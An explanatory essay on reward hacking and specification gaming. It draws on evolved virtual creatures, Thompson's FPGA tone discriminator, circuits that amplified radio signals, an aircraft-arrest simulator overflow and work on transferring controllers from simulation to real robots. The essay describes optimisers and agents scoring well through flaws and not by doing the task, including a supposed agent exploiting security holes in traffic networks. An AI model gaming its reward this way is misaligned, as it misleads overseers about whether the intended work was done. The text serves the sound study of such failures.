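# Failure on transfer as a sign of exploits, and what is lost when AI systems are trained in the real world

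## What is an exploit, and when is it brittle?

Engineers build many artificial intelligence (AI) systems by automated trial and error. A program proposes solutions, which might be wirings of a circuit or rules for moving a robot's legs. A test scores each solution, and the program keeps varying the ones that score higher. The score is usually an imperfect measure of what the engineers want. Some solutions score well because of a flaw in the test or an accidental feature of the place where it runs. Such a solution is an exploit, and researchers call the wider problem reward hacking or specification gaming.

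People have discovered many exploits when a solution that scored well in a simulator, or on one laboratory bench, stopped working on another machine. They investigated the failure and found the flaw behind the score. Some systems, though, learn in the same place where people use them. Nobody moves these systems to a new setting, so their exploits can't be discovered this way.

### Improvement by score alone

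A genetic algorithm works like animal breeding. It starts with a population of random candidates, each with coded instructions that serve as its genes. A formula called the fitness function scores each candidate. The highest-scoring candidates survive, and the program copies, mixes and randomly alters their genes to produce the next generation. For a walking robot, the fitness might be the distance it covers before it falls. This example comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects 32 stories of evolution producing unexpected results.

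Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, through repeated attempts at a task. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a loop in which the agent receives a description of the current state at each time step and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to raise the total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a household robot might get positive rewards for bringing a mug nearer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it.

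Neither method has any information about which routes to a high score the designers had in mind. If one simulated animal walks ten metres and another slides ten metres on a programming error, both get the same fitness and the same chance of offspring. In reinforcement learning the point shows up in the mathematics. The chapter describes everything outside the agent with one function,

p(s′, r | s, a),

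which is the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and the reward r. A robot's motors and sensors sit inside p, and so does the calculation of the reward, because the chapter counts as environment anything that the agent cannot change at will. A bug in a simulator sits inside p as well. The agent learns from samples of p, and no sample carries a mark to show that the designers never meant it to be possible.

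The chapter therefore warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Better algorithms do not solve this problem. As Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues point out in *Specification gaming* (2020), when a specification is slightly wrong, a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

### Creatures that toppled and creatures that twitched

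Karl Sims ran some of the best-known early experiments with simulated evolution. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that set the torque at each joint, and a genetic algorithm evolved the two together. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes populations of several hundred, evolved for tasks such as swimming and moving over land.

On land, a creature's fitness was its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that the early runs instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and falling turns that energy into speed. Some creatures also somersaulted, which kept their speed up for longer. Sims then changed the test to let each body settle under gravity before its movement counted.

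Swimming went wrong for a different reason. A simulator advances time in small steps, and Sims's first version used the Euler method, which is the simplest way to do it:

new position = old position + velocity × Δt.

The method treats velocity as constant during each step of length Δt. If the body is accelerating at a rate a, the formula leaves out a term of about ½a(Δt)². This term hardly matters for a slow paddle stroke but can be large for a part that jerks back and forth. Over many steps, the errors can add up to energy that no muscle supplied. Some of the swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, and the errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims's published system used a more accurate method, which estimates the error and adjusts the step size accordingly.

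These creatures illustrate the basic terms. The *measured score* is the number that training maximises, here average speed. The *intended outcome* is what the designers want that number to stand for, here a body that pushes itself along. An *exploit*, such as toppling or twitching, gets a high measured score through a flaw or accident that the designers did not intend to reward. The *training environment* is the setting that produces the scores during learning, here the simulator, and the *deployment environment* is the setting in which people use the finished system. A *transfer test* runs a finished solution outside its training environment to see whether it still works.

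A solution is *brittle* if it fails when conditions change in ways that should not matter to the task. Sims put an evolved water snake on land, where it had to evolve further before it could crawl. That doesn't make the snake brittle, because moving to land matters to a swimmer. The length of the simulator's time step has nothing to do with swimming. If the time step were halved, a creature that paddles should swim about as well as before, while one that twitches should lose much of its speed. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, since Sims's creatures never left the simulator.

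The toppling creature should pass the same test, because a tall tower falls over in a workshop much as it does in software, and an instrument measuring its speed would record the fall. So only one of Sims's two exploits looks brittle, although neither creature did what he wanted.

### Depending on an accident, and not doing the task

Two different faults are easy to confuse. A solution may do the task but depend on accidental features of the setting where it was developed. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit distinguished two signals perfectly, but only on its own chip and at about the temperature of the laboratory. Or a solution may score well without doing the task, as the toppling creature did, and continue to score well wherever the same scoring formula is used.

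Many familiar examples have both faults. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's rate of the disease. It had learned little about pneumonia itself, and what it had learned didn't help at other hospitals.

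In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. Dharna and colleagues recount that the controller found ways of moving that kept the imitated monsters from shooting, or that put out their fireballs as they formed. Moving this way does not put out fireballs in the real game, so a policy that relies on it fails there.

| | Keeps its result when moved | Loses its result when moved |
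|---|---|---|
| **Does the task** | Light-seeking robots that spin | Thompson's circuit |
| **Scores without doing the task** | Toppling creature (expected from the physics) | X-ray classifier, Doom controller |

A surprising method is not an exploit if it reliably brings about the intended outcome. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that were supposed to drive towards a light. A well-known way of wiring such robots makes them steer smoothly to the light, but some of the evolved robots spun their way there in loops instead. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the classic design failed, and that it coped better with differences between individual robots. Krakovna and colleagues put welcome and unwelcome surprises on a single spectrum and acknowledge that they have no objective way to separate them,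 so somebody has to say what the task was for.

The location of the flaw is a rough guide to whether an exploit will work in a new environment. Dharna and colleagues distinguish a flawed reward, which designers fix by rewriting the reward, from a leaky environment, which they fix by removing bugs or adding constraints. An exploit that relies on a bug stops working in an environment without that bug, but a badly chosen reward remains a problem wherever people use it. The researchers acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to steer its boat in circles round a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Points were a poor proxy for winning, but the exploit also depended on the lagoon, and the agent would probably not have learned it with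 a slightly different layout.

Theorists have a definition that covers scoring well without doing the task, and place plays no part in it. Write r̂ for the reward that training uses and r* for the true reward, the one that would capture what the designers want. Skalse and colleagues, whose 2022 definition *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates, call the two hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

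J(π′; r̂) > J(π; r̂) while J(π′; r*) < J(π; r*),

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. In words, the policy that is truly worse gets the higher measured score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* adds that hackability alone does not settle whether the policy that comes out of training will do good or harm.

Finding that out requires an *independent measure*, which is a way to measure r*, or a decent approximation to it, without relying on r̂. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends routinely keeping one by logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. One of its examples is a drone that collects reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. A battery gauge would show the problem at once, even though the coverage figure for such a drone would look fine in any town.

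### What a move can reveal

Ordinary testing in machine learning is poor at catching a model's dependence on accidental features of the data. The usual practice is to split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to use location where a person would have used shape.

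At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Adding more pictures of the same sort, however many, can't distinguish these rules. Changing the pictures can, but only if the change affects the feature a rule relies on. If the objects vary in size, a network that counts pixels would fail, but one that goes by location would still pass.

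Geirhos and colleagues then define a shortcut as a rule that passes the familiar test but fails a changed one. That suits their purpose, but it makes every shortcut brittle by definition. If we instead define an exploit by how it gets its score, whether exploits fail in new settings becomes an empirical question, and the toppling creature is a reason to doubt that they all do.

People can also catch an exploit without moving the solution to a new setting. Peter Krcah later bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures improved almost tenfold. Lehman and colleagues write that when he watched them, he saw long poles with heavy heads that kicked off, tipped over and swung their feet into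 the air. He could spot the exploit in the same simulator that produced it, partly because a falling pole is easy to recognise.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits found in simulators are relevant to the real world too. They answer the objection that the real world is a place "where there are no simulator bugs" by arguing that a bug is only one instance of a false assumption by the designers, and that designers make false assumptions about the real world as well. For example, someone who builds a program to optimise traffic may assume, without ever thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A sufficiently capable agent could find one. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude from experiments on physical circuits that once an optimiser runs in the real world, the wiring, stray signals in the room and the people nearby can all become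 part of what produces the score.

A solution that relies on a simulator bug will fail outside the simulator. But a security hole in a live traffic network, or a human judge who can be fooled by appearances, is still there after training. Moving solutions from one setting to another has exposed many exploits. When a system is trained in the same place it will be used, exploits have to be found some other way.

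## How did evolved circuits show that they relied on one chip and one room?

A solution can depend on accidents of the physical world as well as on bugs in a simulator. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson and others at the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits by testing every candidate on real hardware instead of in simulation. Some of the resulting circuits worked properly only on one chip, near one temperature or beside one instrument. Thompson's tone discriminator is the most famous of them. The measurements don't support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that it failed completely as soon as it was moved to another chip.

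### A circuit scored on a real chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes an experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. The chip holds a grid of cells. Each cell performs a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours, such as giving a high output only when two inputs are both high, and passes the result on. A string of bits in the chip's memory sets which operation each cell performs and where its inputs come from.

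The chip had 64 by 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell took 18 bits to describe, so a whole circuit took 1,800. That allows 2^1800 different circuits, or roughly 10^542. No setting of the bits could damage the chip, so the genetic algorithm could try any setting.

The circuit had one input and one output. Thompson fed in a square wave, a voltage that flips between high and low, at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second. The output had to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the wave, or a resistor and a capacitor to filter it, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought that a hundred cells could not tell the tones apart.

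The algorithm began with 50 random strings of bits. For each string, a desktop computer configured the chip and played it ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator, which is a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, recorded the output during each burst. The score was

fitness ∝ | k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz) |,

where i is the integrator's reading at the end of a burst and each sum runs over the five bursts of one tone. A circuit therefore scored well if its average output differed strongly between the tones. The vertical bars mean that either tone could be the one with the high output.

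The constants k₁ and k₂ removed an exploit. When both were set to 1, a circuit that just copied its input to its output received a little fitness, because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. The population got stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson then measured the fitness from copying and chose constants that reduced it to zero. Since the flaw was in the measuring equipment, a copying circuit would presumably still have scored on any other chip connected to the same integrator.

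To make each new generation, the program kept the best string unchanged and bred 49 others from high-ranking parents, flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on the five-second tests. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best one was more or less copying its input. At generation 2,800, the output was right apart from rapid glitches on one tone, and after about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no fault on the oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time. He stopped at generation 5,000.

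### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

Thompson then worked out which cells mattered. He traced every path a signal could take to the output and discarded the cells that were not on any of them, which left about half. A program then picked cells at random and clamped them one by one, holding each cell's output constant. It measured the fitness after each clamp and kept the clamp if the score had not dropped. Some cells had too little influence for this automatic test to detect, so Thompson checked them by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for stray spikes.

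The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of these had no connecting path to the output. Yet clamping one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs the wire beside it.

He later studied the circuit for months with his colleague Paul Layzell. They found that when the input went high, the whole circuit became inactive within about 20 nanoseconds and stayed that way until the input fell. Within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output had taken the correct value for the length of the pulse, although nothing in the circuit had been active to time it. They guessed that a tiny stray capacitance, an unintended ability of the chip to store charge, was slowly filling or draining during the pulse. The unconnected cells lay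 along wires where very small delays affected the result. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate small chips reproduced its behaviour.

The chip's makers designed its cells to act as logic gates, with outputs that are either high or low. But each cell is a group of transistors whose voltage can also take any value in between and changes at its own speed. Conventional design rules ensure that these details don't matter. Thompson deliberately left those rules out, and a circuit that used the details earned the same fitness as one that didn't.

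Temperature also mattered, because the circuit could measure time only by the physical properties of its components, which change as a chip warms up. The circuit had evolved with the chip's case at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature the output was steady at one level for any tone below 1.6 kHz and at the other for any tone above 4.5 kHz, which left a good margin around the two training tones. Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In both cases the dividing line between low and high tones shifted, and for one of the training tones the output switched to the wrong level for a small fraction of the time. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range in which the population had evolved, and Thompson thought that nobody could reasonably expect more.

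### What happened when the circuit moved

Thompson then used the final population to configure another 10 by 10 region of the same chip, where slight differences in manufacture would alter the delays and capacitances. The first paper doesn't report a test on a second chip, so Gordon and Bentley overstate the result in *Evolving Hardware*, a review of the field, when they write that the design was not portable to a different FPGA or even to a different area of the same one.

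In the new region, the circuit that had been best in the old one lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another member of the population immediately came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. Thompson let evolution continue there, and it restored perfect performance in 100 generations, compared with 5,000 for the original run. When he moved the new population back to the first region, the leading circuit again lost fitness and a different one worked perfectly.

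Thompson and Layzell's later analysis included a second chip of the same type. The circuit performed worse on that chip, but they did not say that it stopped working or report how much worse it performed.

A loss of 7 percent meant that the circuit was brittle but far from useless. The score depends on the gap between two average voltages, so a circuit would lose about 7 percent if its output were at the wrong level for 7 percent of the time during one of the tones. Thompson imagined that a circuit like this might decode data sent down a telephone line, and such an error rate could be serious for that job.

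Evolution had produced 50 related circuits, and a different one scored highest when the position changed. If Thompson had moved only the top scorer from the original position, he would have learned that it was brittle but missed another circuit that could do the job in the new position.

The tone discriminator did its task. Thompson checked the output independently with an oscilloscope, which showed it switching cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. Anyone who took a circuit's failure after a move as proof of an exploit would have rejected a legitimate solution.

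### Oscillators, an oscilloscope and a radio

Other experiments at Sussex did produce circuits that scored without doing the task. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe Layzell's attempt to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a regular wave of their own. Engineers normally set the timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a circuit without them. The circuits evolved on a board he had built, where a computer could connect ten transistors in any combination by opening and closing switches. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles per second.

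Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score for frequency alone gave the algorithm nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise:

fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the amplitude, f is the average frequency over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency rewards steadiness, and the last bracket is largest when f hits the target. For any signal at or below 60 cycles per second, only the amplitude counted. The purpose of that cut-off was to stop circuits from earning frequency points by picking up the hum of the mains supply, which runs at 50 cycles per second in Britain.

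Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call them the first oscillators evolved on physical hardware to reach their target. When the researchers swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find did not oscillate.

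Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Unplugging it sent a small disturbance through the power supply, despite heavy filtering, and this stopped the oscillation. The circuits didn't need the iron itself, because once the computer had loaded them onto the board again, they worked whether it was on or off. They did need a particular starting condition. If the computer set the switches in a different order while loading a circuit, the circuit failed to oscillate, perhaps because electric charge had built up in different places.

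In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits came to depend on the oscilloscope he used to observe them. The oscilloscope let a tiny current flow to 0 volts through its internal resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuits stopped working when he unplugged it. The circuit worked in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with an ordinary resistor, which confirmed the explanation. Such a dependence is hard to discover because the obvious way to check that a circuit works is to connect an oscilloscope.

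Repairing the equipment could also make evolved circuits fail, even when they stayed on the same bench. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, who led a group working on evolvable systems at NASA, recalled experiments in which researchers had accidentally powered the circuits through a faulty wire. Fixing the wire often killed off many of the most promising circuits.

The exploit appeared in other circuits from the oscillator experiment. These had earned high fitness but showed no stable oscillation on the oscilloscope. Their signals were weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and varied rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms kept the faint signal from draining away. In many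 of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close and stayed up while they remained there.

This was possible because the score rewarded amplification of any signal and sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, during which a radio signal picked up by the circuit could look steady enough. Layzell had guarded against mains hum, another outside signal, but not against radio signals. He told Salon that he felt "a mixture of respect and humor", as when a child solves a familiar problem in an original way.

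The radio circuits look like an environment-bound exploit, one that depends on something found only in the training environment. In a room without computers, they would presumably have had no signal to amplify. But nobody needed to move them, because the oscilloscope showed immediately that they weren't oscillators. Moving them might not have revealed the exploit anyway, because another laboratory would probably have had computers too, and a circuit that picked up their signals could have kept scoring well.

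### Training on several chips at once

All these circuits evolved on physical hardware, so simulator errors could not affect the results. They still became dependent on their surroundings because they evolved on one particular chip in one particular room. Stray capacitance, for example, is a real physical property of a chip, but it may differ on the next one.

In his first paper, Thompson proposed varying the conditions that had stayed constant during evolution by scoring each candidate circuit on about ten chips. The chips would be of the same type but come from separate batches, so that they differed as much as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary too. A circuit would earn a high score only if it worked under all these conditions. Since the chips could run at the same time, the tests would take no longer than before.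 Thompson warned that success was uncertain, because no set of chips can include every combination of conditions a circuit might meet.

Gordon and Bentley report that Thompson listed the conditions that had affected the tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture and packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then took the final population from the earlier experiment and evolved it further on five FPGAs, which he kept at the limits of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This is good evidence that evolving circuits on a varied set of chips can remove much, though not all, of their dependence on any one chip.

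Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, followed this with a new version of the task. According to Gordon and Bentley, they again tested candidates under a range of conditions, but also supplied a steady signal of 6 million cycles per second, which a circuit could use as a clock or ignore. The evolved circuit used it, and behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as on the chip, although the rules had not required a digital design. The original discriminator had never worked in simulation, so the new circuit evidently did not depend on the same hidden physical effects.

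It's hard to say how much of this improvement came from the varied conditions, because the clock was also new. The first discriminator had to keep time using components whose speed changes with temperature, and a steady external clock removes that need. The experiment on five chips is better evidence for the effect of variety alone, because it started from circuits that had evolved without a clock.

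Evolved circuits can also lose robustness. Gordon and Bentley report that Adrian Stoica and colleagues took circuits that worked under ordinary conditions and evolved them further at extreme temperatures, where they had degraded or failed. All of the circuits recovered, but after 200 generations, populations of 50 circuits often did worse under the ordinary conditions in which they had once worked perfectly. Performance at ordinary temperatures no longer affected the score, so selection did not preserve it.

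Stoica's group also mixed hardware with simulation. They had found that circuits evolved on a physical device might not work in software, so in each generation they tested some candidates on the device and others in a simulator, a method Stoica called mixtrinsic evolution. In a later experiment, the group evolved small logic gates using a wide range of tests, including several models of the manufacturing process and a range of voltages and temperatures. When the group ran the full set of tests on each finished gate, only some passed, evidently because each candidate had been given only a share of the tests during evolution. The gates that had been tested across the full range all worked when the group had them made as permanent chips.

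Another way to deal with a changing environment is to evolve a new circuit for each condition. Tech Briefs, an engineering publication, describes a logic gate that evolved at 27 °C and gave a false response that grew as the temperature rose to 180 °C. The engineers evolved another gate for 180 °C. They proposed covering a wide temperature range with a set of circuits, each handling a small part of it.

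### Evolved circuits on a modern chip

Work on FPGAs in Thompson's style largely stopped around 2000. The manufacturer discontinued the chip he had used, and newer chips had secret or encrypted configuration formats, so researchers could no longer tell which bits controlled which parts. Then engineers outside the field worked out the format of a cheap modern FPGA. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used that chip to repeat some of the old experiments.

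The researchers first checked how much supposedly identical chips differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, a long chain of cells in which each passes its signal to the next, and loaded it onto four chips in the same room. The frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 million cycles per second, a spread of about 6 percent. This circuit had not been evolved to suit any of the chips, so we should expect some variation in any design whose timing depends on the speed of its cells. Only a loss of performance well beyond that points to something the evolutionary search added.

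Whitley and colleagues then evolved an oscillator on one chip, using a block of 96 cells and a score modelled on one of Thompson's earlier experiments:

fitness = 1 / |f − n|,

where f is the target frequency and n is the number of pulses counted in one second. After about 75 generations, the best circuit reached the maximum score.

They loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It gave no measurable output on two of them, and on the third it produced a stronger signal at a completely different frequency, about 30,000 cycles per second. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to zero, but normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7 °C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up.

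The popular story about Thompson's circuit, that it stops working on any other chip, fits this one much better. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers tested only one evolved circuit, the best of the final generation, on three chips. Thompson found a nearly perfect replacement in the rest of his population and recovered full performance with a little more evolution, but the researchers don't report trying either approach.

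The oscilloscope also showed that the circuit scored well without oscillating steadily. Its output stayed at a high voltage most of the time and dipped at irregular intervals. The counter registered a pulse whenever the voltage climbed back above 2 volts, so the dips added up to about the right number in a second. In later measurements the frequency missed the target by as much as 100 cycles per second. Whitley and colleagues still regard the task as completed, and suggest that a one-second test may be too short to enforce a steady rhythm. The count was a poor measure of whether the circuit could keep time, and this was already visible on the chip where it evolved.

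They don't think that dependence on one chip is always a defect. Every chip has small flaws, and they argue that a design method that ignores these flaws wastes something a circuit could use. Some engineers already adjust each device individually. Gordon and Bentley describe radio-frequency filters for mobile communications whose components vary slightly from manufacturing. An evolutionary algorithm tunes each filter to correct its own errors, so the makers can use smaller parts that need less power. The settings for one filter don't have to work on another, because nobody intends to transfer them.

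## How do solutions that exploit a simulator fail on a real machine?

Thompson scored every candidate on physical hardware, but this is slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites a small wheeled robot that took 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance, over only 100 generations. Robots also break down, and something has to return them to the start after each trial. A simulator can run faster than real time and never wears out, so most researchers who evolve robot controllers do it in simulation.

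Every simulator is wrong about something. Write s(x) for how well a controller x performs in reality and e(x) for the simulator's error about it. The search sees only their sum:

simulated score(x) = s(x) + e(x).

For a controller picked at random, the error e(x) might be positive or negative, and a modest error would do little harm. But a search that compares thousands of controllers and keeps those with the highest s(x) + e(x) will tend to keep ones with large positive errors. On the real machine, e(x) disappears and the controller scores only s(x), which may be low. Engineers usually know which parts of a simulation they can't trust and avoid relying on them. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) points out that nothing makes an optimisation algorithm do the same.

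A search can make its simulator less accurate. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that Nick Cheney and others evolved in simulation. The simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution shrank the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells back up, which added energy that the robots used to vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change how the program set its time step.

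After one error in a simulator is fixed, the search may exploit another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and his algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model and ran the search again. The new arrangements violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

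### An aircraft that stopped without any force

In 1997 Robert Feldt used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to control a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the controller sets the brake pressure on the drums. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes the controller, which runs once for every 10 metres of cable that roll out. It has to stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms, arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, within 335 metres. It must keep the cable force below 360,000 newtons and the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 times gravity, and stay within another limit that protects the aircraft's structure.

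A simulator calculated where the aircraft stopped and what forces acted on the way. Each controller received penalties for breaking any of four limits, so a perfect controller scored zero. Three of the limits were on how high forces could go.

Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so suspicion fell on the simulator. The controllers were producing a force at the hook so large that the computer could not store the number. The number rolled over to zero, as a mileage counter does when it passes its highest reading, and the simulator sometimes recorded no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

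Simple physics shows that the recorded force was impossible. The heaviest landings in the specification carried 88.1 million joules of energy. To remove that much energy within 335 metres, the system has to apply an average force of at least

88,100,000 J / 335 m ≈ 263,000 N.

An aircraft can't stop on a runway with zero force, and this is clear without a real-world test. Feldt's later experiments show how hard the task really was. He evolved 400 controllers and tested each on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. A large majority had trouble keeping within the deceleration limit for light, fast aircraft, though they often exceeded it only slightly.

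*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) warned that the program that evaluates candidates must be free of errors because it is a "single point of failure". Feldt wanted to evolve many different controllers, hoping they would not all fail on the same landing. An error in the simulator that scored them could have given them all the same fault.

Feldt found the overflow because the scores were too good to believe. If the error had made every force look 10 percent smaller, evolution would probably have produced controllers with good but unremarkable scores, and Feldt would have had less reason to look for a bug. To find errors of that size, somebody has to compare the simulation with a real machine.

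### Noise that a controller cannot rely on

Nick Jakobi, at the University of Sussex, proposed a way to stop controllers from using a simulator's errors. He divided the features of a simulation into those that correspond to something real and those that fill gaps in the model. A controller should transfer if it relies only on the realistic features and can tolerate small inaccuracies in them.

Jakobi scored each controller over several trials and changed the unrealistic features at random from one trial to the next. As with Thompson's varied set of chips, a controller that relies on any of these features scores worse on average than one that ignores them. Jakobi also varied the realistic features, but only by about as much as he thought the simulator might be wrong.

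The changes have to come between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and his colleagues added more noise to every trial of a simulation than the real robot experienced. Because the noise was always present, controllers evolved that depended on it, and they failed miserably on the robot.

Jakobi's first test used the Khepera, a robot less than 6 centimetres across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light shining from one side, and had to turn to that side when it reached a T-junction. The simulator represented this maze as two separate straight corridors. It moved the robot along the first, then rotated it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second, facing the wall. The robot now had a continuous wall behind it, where a real maze would have the opening it had just come through. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials,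 low in others and random in the rest, so that successful controllers had to ignore them. The simulator took about 300 lines of code, and in four hours it ran trials that would have taken a real robot 17 months.

Jakobi loaded one typical evolved controller onto the Khepera, and it turned the right way in all 60 trials. A third of these trials took place in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

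In the second test, a robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps flashed overhead at different frequencies. The simulator assumed little about vision except that the white shapes always looked brighter than the black walls. The controller succeeded in 195 of 200 trials on the real robot, and one of the failures happened while Jakobi was blocking the light. Controllers that his colleagues had earlier evolved for this task on the physical robot were about 80 percent reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps.

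So a crude simulation with the right variation produced a more robust controller than a real room with steady lighting. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Jakobi also used a different kind of neural network. The original kind never learned the task in his simulation, where conditions kept changing. Too much variation can prevent any good controller from evolving.

The method works only for features that the designer thinks to vary, and Jakobi said that identifying these features was the hardest part. Mouret and colleagues object that he gave no general procedure for choosing what to vary or by how much. They think it is hard to know where to add the noise for a walking robot, whose feet may grip or slip in many ways.

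### Mapping where the simulator is wrong

Mouret and colleagues instead measured the simulator's errors and steered the search away from them. They used a four-legged robot with eight motors, each swinging back and forth in a regular wave. Only two numbers could evolve, one that shifted the angle around which the joints swung and one that set the size of the swing. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

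They first evolved controllers in simulation alone and loaded the winner of each run onto the robot. Over ten runs, the winners walked an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 in reality, a drop of 68 percent. The standard deviation rose from 55 to 425 millimetres, which suggests that some winners still walked fairly well while others hardly moved. The simulator predicted poorly when a foot would slip. It was also less reliable for gaits that kept the robot off balance, since a small error can then decide which way the body falls.

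Only two numbers varied between controllers, so the researchers could map almost every possible controller. They ran 5,500 tests on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulated map had four main fitness peaks, but the real one seemed to have only one important peak. In one corner of the map, controllers did very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. Elsewhere, many controllers covered more than 900 millimetres in both. The simulator was good enough as long as the search stayed where its predictions were accurate.

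To measure the disagreement for a controller x, they tracked the centre of the robot's body in simulation and in reality and added up the squared distances between the two paths:

D(x) = Σₜ ‖c_sim(t) − c_real(t)‖²,

where c(t) is the position of the centre at time t. The smaller D is, the more *transferable* the controller. A simpler version compares only the distances covered, but it could miss a controller that travels equally far by a different route. A large D shows that the simulator mispredicted a controller, which can happen to an honest gait as well as to an exploit.

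The algorithm estimates D from a few tests, because measuring it for every controller would mean running them all on the robot. For a new controller, it takes a weighted average of the results from controllers it has already tested, giving the most weight to the most similar ones. Similarity depends on the distance covered in simulation, the average height of the body and the direction the robot faces at the end.

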